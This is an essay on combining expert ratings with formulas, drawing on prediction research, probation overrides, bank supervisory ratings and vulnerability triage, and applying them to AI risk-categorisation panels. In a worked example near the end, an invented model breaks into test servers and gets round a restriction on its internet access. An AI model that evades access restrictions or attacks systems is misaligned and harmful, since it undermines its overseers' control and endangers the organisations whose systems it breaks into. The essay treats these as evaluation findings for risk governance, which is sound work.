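A panel that discusses six ratings to agree on one category could instead combine them with a formula. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with formulas since 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether an expert who combines facts about a person in their head predicts better than a fixed rule applied to the same facts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count a case conference among colleagues as judgement, so the comparison also covers committees. Meehl's book covered between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how one counts them, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

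### Two large comparisons

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove, David Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement in predicting health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly lost in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview material.

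*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compares formulas with human judgement in hiring and university admissions, where the judges usually knew the job or the course well. It covers 17 studies with 25 separate samples. In each, it compares how strongly the formula and the human judgement correlated with what later happened, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

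| Outcome | Formula | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A formula looks better than it is if researchers fit its weights to the same people they test it on. Under the strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but experts did not outperform it on any. Even the formulas left most of the variation in job performance unexplained. Their correlation of 0.44 accounts for about 19% of it, against 8% for the experts' 0.28.

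Four of the samples compared a formula with a group's judgement, and in each the formula's correlation with the outcome was higher, by 0.09 to 0.26. The most relevant of the four covers 141 candidates whom assessors had watched doing exercises. The group's overall rating correlated 0.16 with later job performance, while an unweighted sum of the exercise scores correlated 0.28. The group had also seen the candidates' ability tests, which the sum left out. There are exceptions elsewhere in the data, including a sample of 38 students in which teachers' ratings correlated 0.74 with the outcome and the formula 0.54.

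### Crude weights are often enough

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that the weights in a formula hardly need to be right, which suggests that a formula can help even a designer who lacks good data for setting them. He compared human judges with weighted sums that used random weights, equal weights, or weights that researchers had fitted to past cases and then tried on new ones. The random weights always pointed in the sensible direction, so a better test score never counted against a student.

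| Prediction | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The judges were 29 clinical psychologists in the first row and 80 other graduate students in the second. The third row is the best known because its judges were the admissions committee that had accepted the students, but it is also the weakest evidence. The committee's rating scale had changed, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for the committee's figure. With so few students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the 0.48 for equal weights.

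Equal weights can beat fitted ones because fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the data. Dawes says fitting becomes worthwhile at 15 or 20 past cases for each item in the formula.

### Why formulas do well

Experts weigh the same kind of evidence differently from case to case, often without noticing. An assessor might treat a failed safeguard test as decisive for one model but discount it for another because she recently had a reassuring interview with the developer. These inconsistencies mostly add noise to her predictions rather than improving them.

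The lens model, a standard description of judgement that Kuncel and colleagues use, separates the two effects:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

Here Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the outcome, Rₛ is how consistently the judge follows her usual weights, and G is how closely those weights resemble the best ones. C measures insight, which is how closely her departures from her usual weights track the part of the outcome that the best sum doesn't predict.

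A judge with Rₑ = 0.5, G = 0.9, Rₛ = 0.7 and no special insight (C = 0) has an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.32. Applying her usual weights mechanically would raise Rₛ to 1 and accuracy to 0.45. She would need a C of about 0.22 to match that, but C is typically zero or very small, according to research that Kuncel and colleagues cite. Formulas that imitate a judge do tend to beat the judge. In Dawes's second example, the formulas scored 0.50 and the students they imitated scored 0.33.

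Dawes thought people, including experts, were good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they found. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and then rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the doctors' recorded observations did predict survival. The AI equivalent would be to trust the five assessors' ratings in each domain more than their overall impression of the model.

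This research supports applying some fixed rule to the running example, but it leaves open whether that rule should be an average, which returns 2.0, or an override, which returns 5. A highest-rating rule also treats every case the same way, so it is a formula in Meehl's terms. Kuncel and colleagues count decision trees among the mechanical methods, and they report from earlier reviews that the choice of formula matters much less than whether people or a rule combine the information. Hospital early-warning scores come closer to testing the choice between an average and an override, but their vital signs all predict one outcome.

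### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which an expert should ignore the formula. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but the expert learns that the professor has just broken his leg and is in a cast. The expert should change the prediction without waiting for a study of how broken legs affect cinema visits.

The example works because the fact is easy to verify, has an obvious effect and is too rare for the formula to include. An AI panel might face a similar case if all six ratings assumed that the developer controlled access to a model, and the panel then learned that criminals had stolen the model's weights the previous night.

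The formula already includes the cyber rating of 5 in the running example, so the rating is not a broken leg in this sense. The formula just gives it too little influence. If the designers think a 5 should decide the category, they can write that into the rule and apply it to every model, rather than rely on a panel to notice each time that the average looks wrong.

Meehl worried that people would too often think they had found a "broken leg", a rare fact that justifies overriding a formula. Suppose a formula sorts 100 systems into acceptable and risky, and gets 80 right. A panel then reverses ten of its results. With only two categories, a reversal is right exactly when the formula was wrong, so if the panel is right about three of the ten, accuracy falls from 80 to 76. The reversals improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

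But accuracy in this sense weights every error equally. If all ten reversals moved systems into the risky category, the panel avoided three misses and added seven false alarms. An organisation that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm would see that as a large improvement.

### What professionals do with the freedom to depart

Criminal justice provides the largest body of evidence on overrides. Probation and prison staff use scored questionnaires to estimate how likely people are to reoffend, and many systems let staff override the resulting category. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, studied the records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff had changed the category in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those changes were to a higher risk category. The adjusted categories generally predicted reoffending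 less well than the unadjusted ones.

Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, had earlier found a similar pattern among people convicted of sexual offences. When staff overrode the tool, they mostly raised the risk level, and predictions became less accurate. *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, a page by MHS, which sells such tools, cites one study in which staff overrode 74% of the results for this group, so their judgement had largely replaced the tool.

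Grant Duwe and Michael Rocque found that Minnesota prison staff made predictions of sexual reoffending worse when they overruled a prediction tool. Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* summarises their four-year follow-up of 650 people released in 2012.

The American federal probation system allows overrides on stated policy grounds, including sexual offences, persistent violence and mental health problems. These grounds are more like the facts listed in the AI Act than like a hunch. Yet *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) suggests that policy overrides can also weaken prediction. A fact that sounds decisive may be only weakly related to the outcome the tool was built to predict, so designers who put such a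 fact in a rule should test it if they can.

An upward override can make the high category less predictive of reoffending. Suppose 60 of 100 people in the high category reoffend, and 30 of 100 in the medium category. If staff move 20 typical medium cases up, the rate in the high category falls from 60% to 55% (66 of 120), while the rate in the medium category stays at 30%.

But these studies may slightly understate the quality of the staff's judgement. People in a higher category usually get closer supervision, which could prevent some of the reoffending that would have proved the officer right, though it could also catch offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. An officer may also raise someone's level because a new offence would be terrible, not because it is likely, and counting reoffenders doesn't measure severity. Most safety overrides in AI governance have the same motive,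 so their designers may knowingly accept some loss of accuracy.

The evidence from hiring avoids some of these problems, since a manager who overrules a test is trying to find a good worker, not to prevent a disaster. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had mostly made exceptions because of information the test missed, their workers should have stayed longer.

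Length of stay is a narrow measure of a good hire, and these were routine jobs with high turnover. But the managers had met the applicants, knew the work and had good reason to choose well, so the result is hard to attribute to laziness or carelessness.

### How far this carries over to AI risk

These studies had hundreds or thousands of similar cases with known outcomes. Researchers studying severe AI harms don't have that many similar cases and can't find out what happened in each. By Dawes's ratio, designers scoring six domains would need 90 to 120 systems with known outcomes before fitted weights were worth using. If one system in a hundred caused severe harm, that set would include about one case of the harm the formula is meant to predict.

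Dawes would reply that this is exactly when to use equal weights. He discusses a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use, where nobody could run a study first. Politicians and campaigners had been arguing about particular bullets. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman got them to name their aims instead, which were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each aim. Nobody could agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The city adopted the resulting bullet, which the experts had rated better than the existing one at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause injury.

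The Denver method separates questions of fact from questions of value, which is attractive for AI risk as well. But its success was that the parties agreed, not that injuries measurably fell. The task was also to choose among alternatives, whereas a risk category has no fixed number of places to fill. Dawes defends correlation as a measure because most social decisions involve picking the best few from a list, such as students for a fixed number of places. There may be no dangerous models this year, or five, and a rule that ranks models perfectly can still put the cut-off in the wrong place.

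The finding that weights hardly matter also depends on looking at all cases together. If two ratings X and Y are unrelated and equally variable, the sums 2X + Y and X + 2Y have a correlation of 0.80, so they rank many cases similarly. But a model rated 5 for X and 1 for Y scores 3.67 with the first set of weights and 2.33 with the second, after dividing each sum by 3 to return to the rating scale. Under the cut-offs given earlier, it is high-risk by the first formula and low-risk by the second. Overrides exist for lopsided cases like this, which are too rare to affect a correlation much.

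A further objection is that threats change, so a formula built for past models will fit future ones badly. Kuncel and colleagues give three answers to a similar objection about jobs. They say that the components of job performance have been stable for decades, but this doesn't carry over to AI, where a kind of attack that no model could carry out last year may be routine now. They also say that a weighted sum keeps most of its predictive power unless some item starts to predict the opposite outcome, which helps only if the new danger falls within a domain that the formula already covers. Finally, they say that if circumstances did change, experts could put new weights into the formula and still beat their own case-by-case judgement. This seems to apply to AI as well, although nobody has tested it there.

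Finally, the inputs to an AI risk formula are themselves judgements. A formula can still work with these, as Einhorn's did with the doctors' judgements, but its results can only be as consistent as the inputs. In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System turns a set of multiple-choice answers about a flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. Julia Wunder, Andreas Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 of its users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) and found that they answered some of the questions inconsistently even for common types of flaw. When 59 of them later scored the same flaws again using the same formula, 68% gave different severity ratings.

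### Missing feedback weakens experts too

This evidence does not show that AI risk should be left to committees. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who distrusted expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who had long documented its successes, agreed that intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had the chance to learn through quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players often meet both conditions, but an assessor of catastrophic AI risk meets neither and may have rated thirty models without finding out whether any of the ratings was right.

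Without known outcomes, no one can show that a formula works, and experts can't gain the experience that would justify trusting them over it. Dawes had heard many people say that better judges, or more important outcomes, would reverse his results. He called this arguing from a vacuum, because in 25 years none of them had produced an example. Advocates of committees for AI risk have no examples either, though in this field advocates of formulas also lack them.

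Some relevant outcomes arrive quickly. A developer could use both its panel and its formula to predict which models' safeguards outsiders will break within three months, then check the predictions. After a few dozen models, it would have some evidence of how well each method predicts ordinary failures, but the more accurate one may not also be better at predicting a catastrophe.

### Agreement between AI risk assessors

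No published study appears to have compared the risk categories assessors gave AI systems with the harm those systems later caused. There is some evidence on the more modest question of whether assessors can classify systems consistently, but little of it is direct.

In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, assessed 106 business AI systems under a draft of the AI Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide on the other 40%. The final text differs from the draft, so the undecided share may have changed. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), Bill Marino and colleagues had legal experts read 120 excerpts from technical documents and judge whether the invented AI systems described in them complied with parts of the Act. They then tested how closely language models matched the experts. The study covers compliance rather than risk category, and its standard of correctness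 is expert opinion. The disagreement over severity in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is another reason to expect that two panels would often choose different categories.

In Cochrane's RoB 2, a tool for assessing medical trials, the overall judgement can't be better than the worst domain. Silvia Minozzi and colleagues (2020) asked four reviewers to apply it independently to 70 trials. The reviewers' agreement on the overall judgement was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. A rule that relies on the worst domain is sensitive to small differences. If two teams agree on each of five domains 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent across domains, they agree on all five only 59% of the time, and a single disagreement can be enough to change the overall judgement.

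A study of AI risk categories would need the same correction for chance. If two teams each put 90% of systems in the low-risk class at random, they will agree on about 82% of them. Even agreement beyond chance would not show that the categories were right, because both teams may have relied on the same flawed test.

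## Designs that combine scores, overrides and a panel

Nobody has shown that a formula or a panel classifies severe AI risks accurately, so an organisation has reason not to leave the whole decision to either. It can use the composite score to decide which models the panel looks at first, and send a model to fuller review whenever an assessor gives a severe rating. The panel then sets the category and records its reasons. This limits the effect of errors in the score or the trigger, which can delay a review or add an unnecessary one but cannot set the category.

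The parts can still interfere with each other. Suppose 40 models are waiting, the panel handles two a week, and staff order the queue by average rating. The model in the running example, with its score of 2.0, might be 35th and wait four months, despite having the worst cyber rating in the queue. The trigger therefore has to move a model to the front of the queue as well as deepen its review.

Bank supervisors have combined ratings in this way since the 1970s. They rate several aspects of a bank, then form an overall judgement that has legal consequences. They publicly debate how much one bad rating should count.

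### The American CAMELS rating

American examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The initials spell CAMELS. They then give the bank a composite rating on the same scale. The running example also uses six ratings from 1 to 5.

According to *Composite Rating and Supervisory Actions*, a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation training text for bankers, examiners set the composite by giving more weight to whatever is most critical to the bank's health, rather than by taking the arithmetic average. Management counts heavily because poor oversight can affect every part of a bank. Asset quality also counts heavily because bad loans tend to cause problems in other areas.

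Written definitions limit this freedom. The Federal Reserve Board notes in the Federal Register (2025) that a bank with a composite of 2 is "fundamentally sound" and generally has no component rated worse than 3. A bank rated 4 for liquidity and 1 for everything else averages 1.5, but it would not normally qualify for a 2. The definition works as a veto threshold, though the word "generally" allows exceptions.

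When people combine ratings by judgement, nobody sets the weights, and anyone who wants to know them has to estimate them from the decisions. The American supervisors estimated them for 2000 to 2025 and found that the management rating had influenced the composite most, particularly in recent years. The 1996 rules had told examiners to give management "special consideration". In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates the supervisors, proposed deleting that instruction (Federal Register, 2026).

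Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises national banks, wanted the proposal to go further. He objected that the management rating often reflected faults examiners had already counted under other components, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026).

The FFIEC also asked whether examiners should have to give extra justification when one component drives the composite. That requirement would make the examiner justify letting a serious rating decide, whereas an override makes whoever wants to disregard the rating justify doing so. Both discourage unexplained decisions, but if nobody writes the justification, the serious rating decides under an override and does not under the extra requirement.

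FFIEC (2026) announced the final CAMELS revision on 4 December 2026 and kept the basic structure. The OCC still has to adopt the revision, and its examiners will use the earlier version until it does, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

The May proposal cites research in which supervisors' ratings were more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet figures alone. Examiners also see confidential information that isn't in the balance sheet, so their advantage may come from what they know rather than how they combine it. A fairer test of judgement against formulas would compare examiners' composite ratings with a fixed formula applied to the same six component ratings.

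### How far supervisors may move a calculated score

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, reviews each bank's business model, governance, and risks to capital and liquidity every year. In the second of the review's three phases, the ECB produces an automated "anchoring score" for the level of risk. In the third, supervisors look more closely and apply their judgement. The ECB (2025) then gives the bank an overall score from 1 to 4, with 4 the riskiest.

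Under the method the ECB described in its booklets from the late 2010s, supervisors could use their judgement to improve the automated score by at most one grade or worsen it by at most two. The ECB has since reworked parts of the procedure, so these limits may have changed.

| Automated score | Best score after judgement | Worst score after judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
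| 4 | 3 | 4 |

A lenient supervisor can't lower a bank's automated score from 4 to 2. Supervisors have more room to raise a score, which makes sense if missing a danger does more harm than being too cautious. But they still can't raise a 1 to a 4, whatever they discover.

In the running example, a panel that started from the score of 2.0 on the five-level scale and could raise it by at most two levels could not go above 4, even though three of the five assessors privately rated cyber misuse at 5. Designers who want such limits for AI could exempt any severe finding that a second team has confirmed. Dropping the upward limit would be riskier, since probation and prison staff mostly raised people's risk levels and usually made the predictions worse.

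*The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, a summary of an ECB working paper, finds that supervisors use their freedom to adjust the component weights to reflect qualitative information, which smooths out fluctuations in the final score. Smoothing helps when the fluctuations are noise, but a smoothed score will lag when a bank has really got worse within a year. An AI model can change more between two versions than most banks do in a year.

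### The Federal Reserve and the single deficient rating

The Federal Reserve rates the holding companies of large banks on three components: capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Each component is rated Broadly Meets Expectations, Conditionally Meets Expectations, Deficient-1 or Deficient-2. Deficient-1 means that problems put the firm's ability to stay sound through a range of conditions at significant risk, and Deficient-2 means that they already threaten its soundness.

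Under rules from 2018, a firm lost its "well managed" status if it received one deficient rating of either kind. Firms without that status face limits on new activities and on buying other financial companies. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Board voted six to one to relax the rule (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025).

| Component ratings | Well managed under the 2018 rule? | Well managed under the 2025 rule? |
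|---|---|---|
| All three at least conditionally meet expectations | Yes | Yes |
| One Deficient-1, the others at least conditionally meet expectations | No | Yes |
| Two or three Deficient-1 | No | No |
| Any Deficient-2 | No | No |

The Board also stopped presuming that a Deficient-1 would lead to enforcement action, but kept that presumption for a Deficient-2. So it raised the veto threshold by one level and added a count rule below it. Under similar rules, a 5 for cyber misuse in the running example would still bar a favourable category, but a single 4 would not.

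Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, led the majority. In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework Proposal*, Bowman (2025) pointed out that nearly two-thirds of the large financial holding companies were not "well managed" although their capital and liquidity were far above the requirements. She blamed a rule that based the rating on a single deficiency rather than on the whole firm. According to the Board's Federal Register notice, firms without "well managed" status had a core capital ratio about three percentage points higher, on average, than firms with it.

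The Board also estimated how losing the status affects firms' asset growth. Downgraded firms' assets grew by about 3.5% in the year before the downgrade and about 1.1% in the year after. Assets at firms that always kept the status grew by about 6.7% a year. The Board concedes that the problems behind a downgrade, or the work of fixing them, could explain some of the slowdown.

One objection in the public comments was that Congress had made "well capitalized" and "well managed" separate tests, so good capital does not prove good management. The Board accepted that the tests are distinct but held that financial strength is still relevant. This is partly persuasive in banking, because capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, including poor controls. Good ratings in most AI domains don't absorb losses in this way, so an AI developer can't simply adopt the majority's argument.

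Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the change. Barr (2025) warned in *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework* that a firm could now have material weaknesses in its capital planning and serious deficiencies in cybersecurity, internal audit and controls on money laundering, and still count as well managed. He had already opposed the proposal in July, when he said in *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework Proposal* (Barr, 2025) that it would give firms less reason to fix their problems, and that allowing badly managed firms to buy others would make failures more likely and more expensive. The Board replied that a firm still has to fear a further downgrade to Deficient-2.

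Barr also thought the change unlawful. The statute requires at least a satisfactory rating for management "if such a rating is given", and he regards the governance rating as a management rating. The Board says that none of the three components is a management rating, because each covers some aspects of management. Congress had in effect written a veto into the law, and whether it applied depended on how the Board classified one of its own components.

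Adriana Kugler, a governor who abstained in July, took a middle position. She agreed that one discrete deficiency should not settle a firm's status. But she noted in *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework Proposal* (Kugler, 2025) that a firm with several deficiencies could keep its status if they all fell under the same component. She favoured a composite rating based on the whole firm, which Barr later called the more moderate option. The Board left out the composite rating, saying that no commenter had supported it.

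Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, came up repeatedly in the comments. Critics said that its parent company would have been "well managed" under the new rule. The Board answered that the failure involved much broader faults in risk management and supervision. The case partly supports the critics, because a firm with a single deficient component can be in real danger, but the strict rule was in force at the time and did not prevent the failure.

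The Board ran the old and new rules on the same 36 firms, using ratings from the third quarter of 2025. Under the old rule, 17 firms were not well managed. Under the new rule, the number fell to 10 based on the holding companies' ratings alone, or 14 when the ratings of their banks and other operations were included. Several firms had been failing more than one test, so relaxing one test did not make them well managed.

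By 2026 about 80% of large institutions were rated well managed, up from around 60% in 2025 and less than 40% in 2024, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. These figures are a poor guide to whether the banks became safer, because the Federal Reserve had revised the 2025 figure to fit the new rule and had told examiners to pay less attention to procedural shortcomings. To know what caused the next improvement, an organisation that changes its rules for AI models should rerun old cases under both versions, as the Federal Reserve did.

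### A decision tree for software flaws

Security teams often fix software flaws in the order of their scores under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In 2019 Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed an alternative, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC. It replaces the score with a decision tree that ends in an action.

In the version used by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, analysts settle four points:

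- whether attackers are exploiting the flaw (no sign of it, a published demonstration, or active attacks)
- whether they can automate the attack
- whether it gives them partial or total control
- how much damage it could do to the organisation's mission and to the public (low, medium or high)

This makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 possible paths. Each ends in one of four decisions, from "Track" (repair the flaw on the normal schedule) to "Act" (repair it as soon as possible, with senior managers involved).

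A tree can make the effect of one answer depend on the others, which neither a weighted sum nor a highest-rating rule can do. If a flaw in a system of medium importance allows automated attacks and total control, the decision is "Track", the lowest level, when there is no sign of exploitation, and "Act", the highest, when there are active attacks. But if attackers can't automate the attack, gain only partial control and can do little damage, the decision stays at "Track" even when they are actively exploiting the flaw.

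Somebody has to decide the outcome of every path in advance, which is practical for 36 paths. Six AI domains with five levels each have 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and reducing each domain to three levels still leaves 729. An AI version would therefore have to begin with a few broad questions, such as whether any domain has a severe rating and whether a second team has confirmed it.

### A screen for biological tools and a tree of results

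In 2025 RAND, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published an index of AI tools for biological research. They assessed 57 tools and placed 13 in a red group and 15 in an amber one. Both groups go on to closer assessment, and specialists make the final judgement.

The screen sends 28 of the 57 tools (49%) to the specialists, which halves their work if the other 29 really are of low concern. The index alone cannot establish that, but specialists could check by fully assessing ten of the 29, chosen at random. If five of the 29 belonged in a higher group, the sample would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

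NIST, the American standards institute, designed its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) to keep more detail than a single number would. The index arranges the results of an AI evaluation as a tree. The lowest level holds individual observations, such as testers' answers to questions about a conversation with the system, and each level above summarises the one below.

Suppose the cyber branch for the example model combines two tests, one of refusals, rated 1, and one of break-ins, rated 5. If the designers average the ratings, the branch shows a 3, though a panel member who opens it will see the 5. Someone still has to choose an aggregation rule for every junction in a tree, but the tree makes a poor choice easier to spot and undo.

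### The running example, worked to a decision

The pieces fit together in many ways. One workable set of rules, with invented numbers, is this:

1. Five assessors privately rate the six domains. Staff take the median rating in each domain and average the six medians to order the queue.
2. A single 5 from any assessor moves the model to the front. A team that did not run the original test then checks the finding, and the developer may not release the model publicly for up to 30 days meanwhile.
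3. The panel agrees on final ratings. The worst one gives a provisional category: low for 1 or 2, medium for 3, high for 4 or 5. If at least four domains are rated 3 or more, the category rises by one level.
4. The panel may lower a rating that set off a check only because of new evidence. Members can attach a written dissent, and every category has a review date.

The table applies these rules to the original example, to a version in which the cyber rating turns out to be wrong, and to a model rated 3 in every domain.

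| Step | Cyber risk confirmed | Cyber rating corrected to 2 | Six ratings of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the queue | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Does a 5 trigger a check? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result of the check | Attack reproduced | Attack fails | No check |
| Score after the panel | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Domains rated 3 or more | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Category | High | Low | High |

In the confirmed-risk case, the assessors privately rate cyber misuse at 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2, giving a median of 5. The model's score of 2.0 would leave it near the back of the queue, but a single 5 is enough to bring it forward. The second team sets up a new, fully updated server and gives the model no hints. The model breaks in on six of ten attempts.

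After seeing this result, the assessors now give 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. Nobody objects to a 5, and the category is high. In this organisation, that means the developer cannot release the model publicly until it has shown that the safeguards resist retraining, though selected security teams may use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

The member who gave a 4 writes a dissent. She accepts the high category but points out that both teams attacked the same type of server, and says failed attacks on two other common types would support her lower rating. Her dissent can't change the category, because 4 and 5 both lead to high, but it gives the next panel a specific test to run. The review is due in six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

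**The corrected rating.** This time the second team finds that the server in the original test had missed two years of security updates. On an updated server, the model fails in all 30 attempts. A model that succeeds one time in five would fail 30 times in a row about 0.1% of the time. It would fail ten times in a row 11% of the time, so ten failures would have been weaker evidence.

The panel lowers the cyber rating to 2, which brings the average down to 1.5 and the category to low. Rule 4 allows this because the evidence changed. It would have kept the rating at 5 if the two unworried assessors had only persuaded the others that a 5 seemed harsh. The original 5 stays in the record with the reason the panel lowered it. Resolving the false alarm took a second test and up to 30 days.

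A careful panel member might hesitate to score cyber misuse as low as 2, because many hospitals and town halls run servers that are just as out of date. With a score of 3, the model would be rated medium.

The third model has a moderate rating of 3 in six domains. No assessor gives it a 5, so no check takes place, but its score of 3.0 still puts it near the front of the queue. Its worst rating alone would make it medium, but the count rule raises it to high because six domains are at 3.

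Before accepting that, the panel looks for double counting of the kind Gould complained about. It finds that the ratings for cyber misuse and loss of control rest on the same test, in which the model got round a restriction on its internet access. Counting them as one leaves five problems, still above the required four. If three of the six had been duplicates, the model would have stayed at medium.

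The count rule suits the doubling scale, on which six ratings of 3 represent about as much harm as the original example. On the tenfold scale, six ratings of 3 represent less harm than a single 4, so designers who accept that scale should use the count rule only to start a fuller review.

### Testing a design before and after use

The designers can start by varying the numbers they chose. If every possible set of weights for the six domains is equally likely, a weighted score with cut-offs of 2.5 and 3.5 puts the original example in the low category 83% of the time, medium 16% and high 1%. An organisation that relied on such a score would need a strong justification for its particular weights. In the combined design, the weights affect only the model's place in the queue, and the trigger overrides that.

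The count rule needs the same test. The designers can change "at least four domains" to three and then five, and recategorise every model the organisation has already rated. If most models stay in the same category, the choice hardly matters, but if a third of them move, the designers should be able to explain why they chose four.

The next cases are invented, and each has one severe risk. Six are enough to start with, each scoring 5 in a different domain and 1 in all the others. An equal-weight average puts all six in the low category, while the rules above put them in the high category once the second team confirms the finding.

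In a harder case, only one assessor gives a 5 and the other four give a 1. The median is then 1, and so is the score. The trigger still works because staff apply it to the individual ratings. If a programmer had applied it to the medians instead, the panel would not have seen the concern. Mistakes like this are easy to make in a spreadsheet and hard to notice in ordinary use.

These cases test only the arithmetic. Staff can also test the assessors by hiding a serious finding in the evidence pack for an imaginary model and checking whether they rate it properly. A perfect result on a few such packs is only mildly reassuring, because assessors who miss a quarter of serious findings would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. Staff should also include some packs for harmless models that contain an alarming result from a faulty test, so that assessors don't learn to give everything a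 5.

A second panel can then rate the same models without seeing the first panel's work. Suppose each panel puts 70% of models in low, 20% in medium and 10% in high, and they agree on 85% of them. By chance alone they would agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54%. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is

(0.85 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.67,

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The organisation should also look at the disagreements one by one. Fifteen models that one panel calls medium and the other high are a nuisance, whereas a single model that one calls low and the other high suggests that a panel missed something important.

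Staff should log every override with the score, the category before and after, the evidence, the people responsible and what happened later. Because severe risks rarely produce an outcome to record, each entry can also include a prediction to check by the review date. For the original example, the prediction might be that outside researchers will reproduce the break-in within six months.

The log also has to include overrides that a member requested and the panel refused. If staff record only accepted overrides, they can count false alarms but cannot find the cases where the panel was wrong to refuse.
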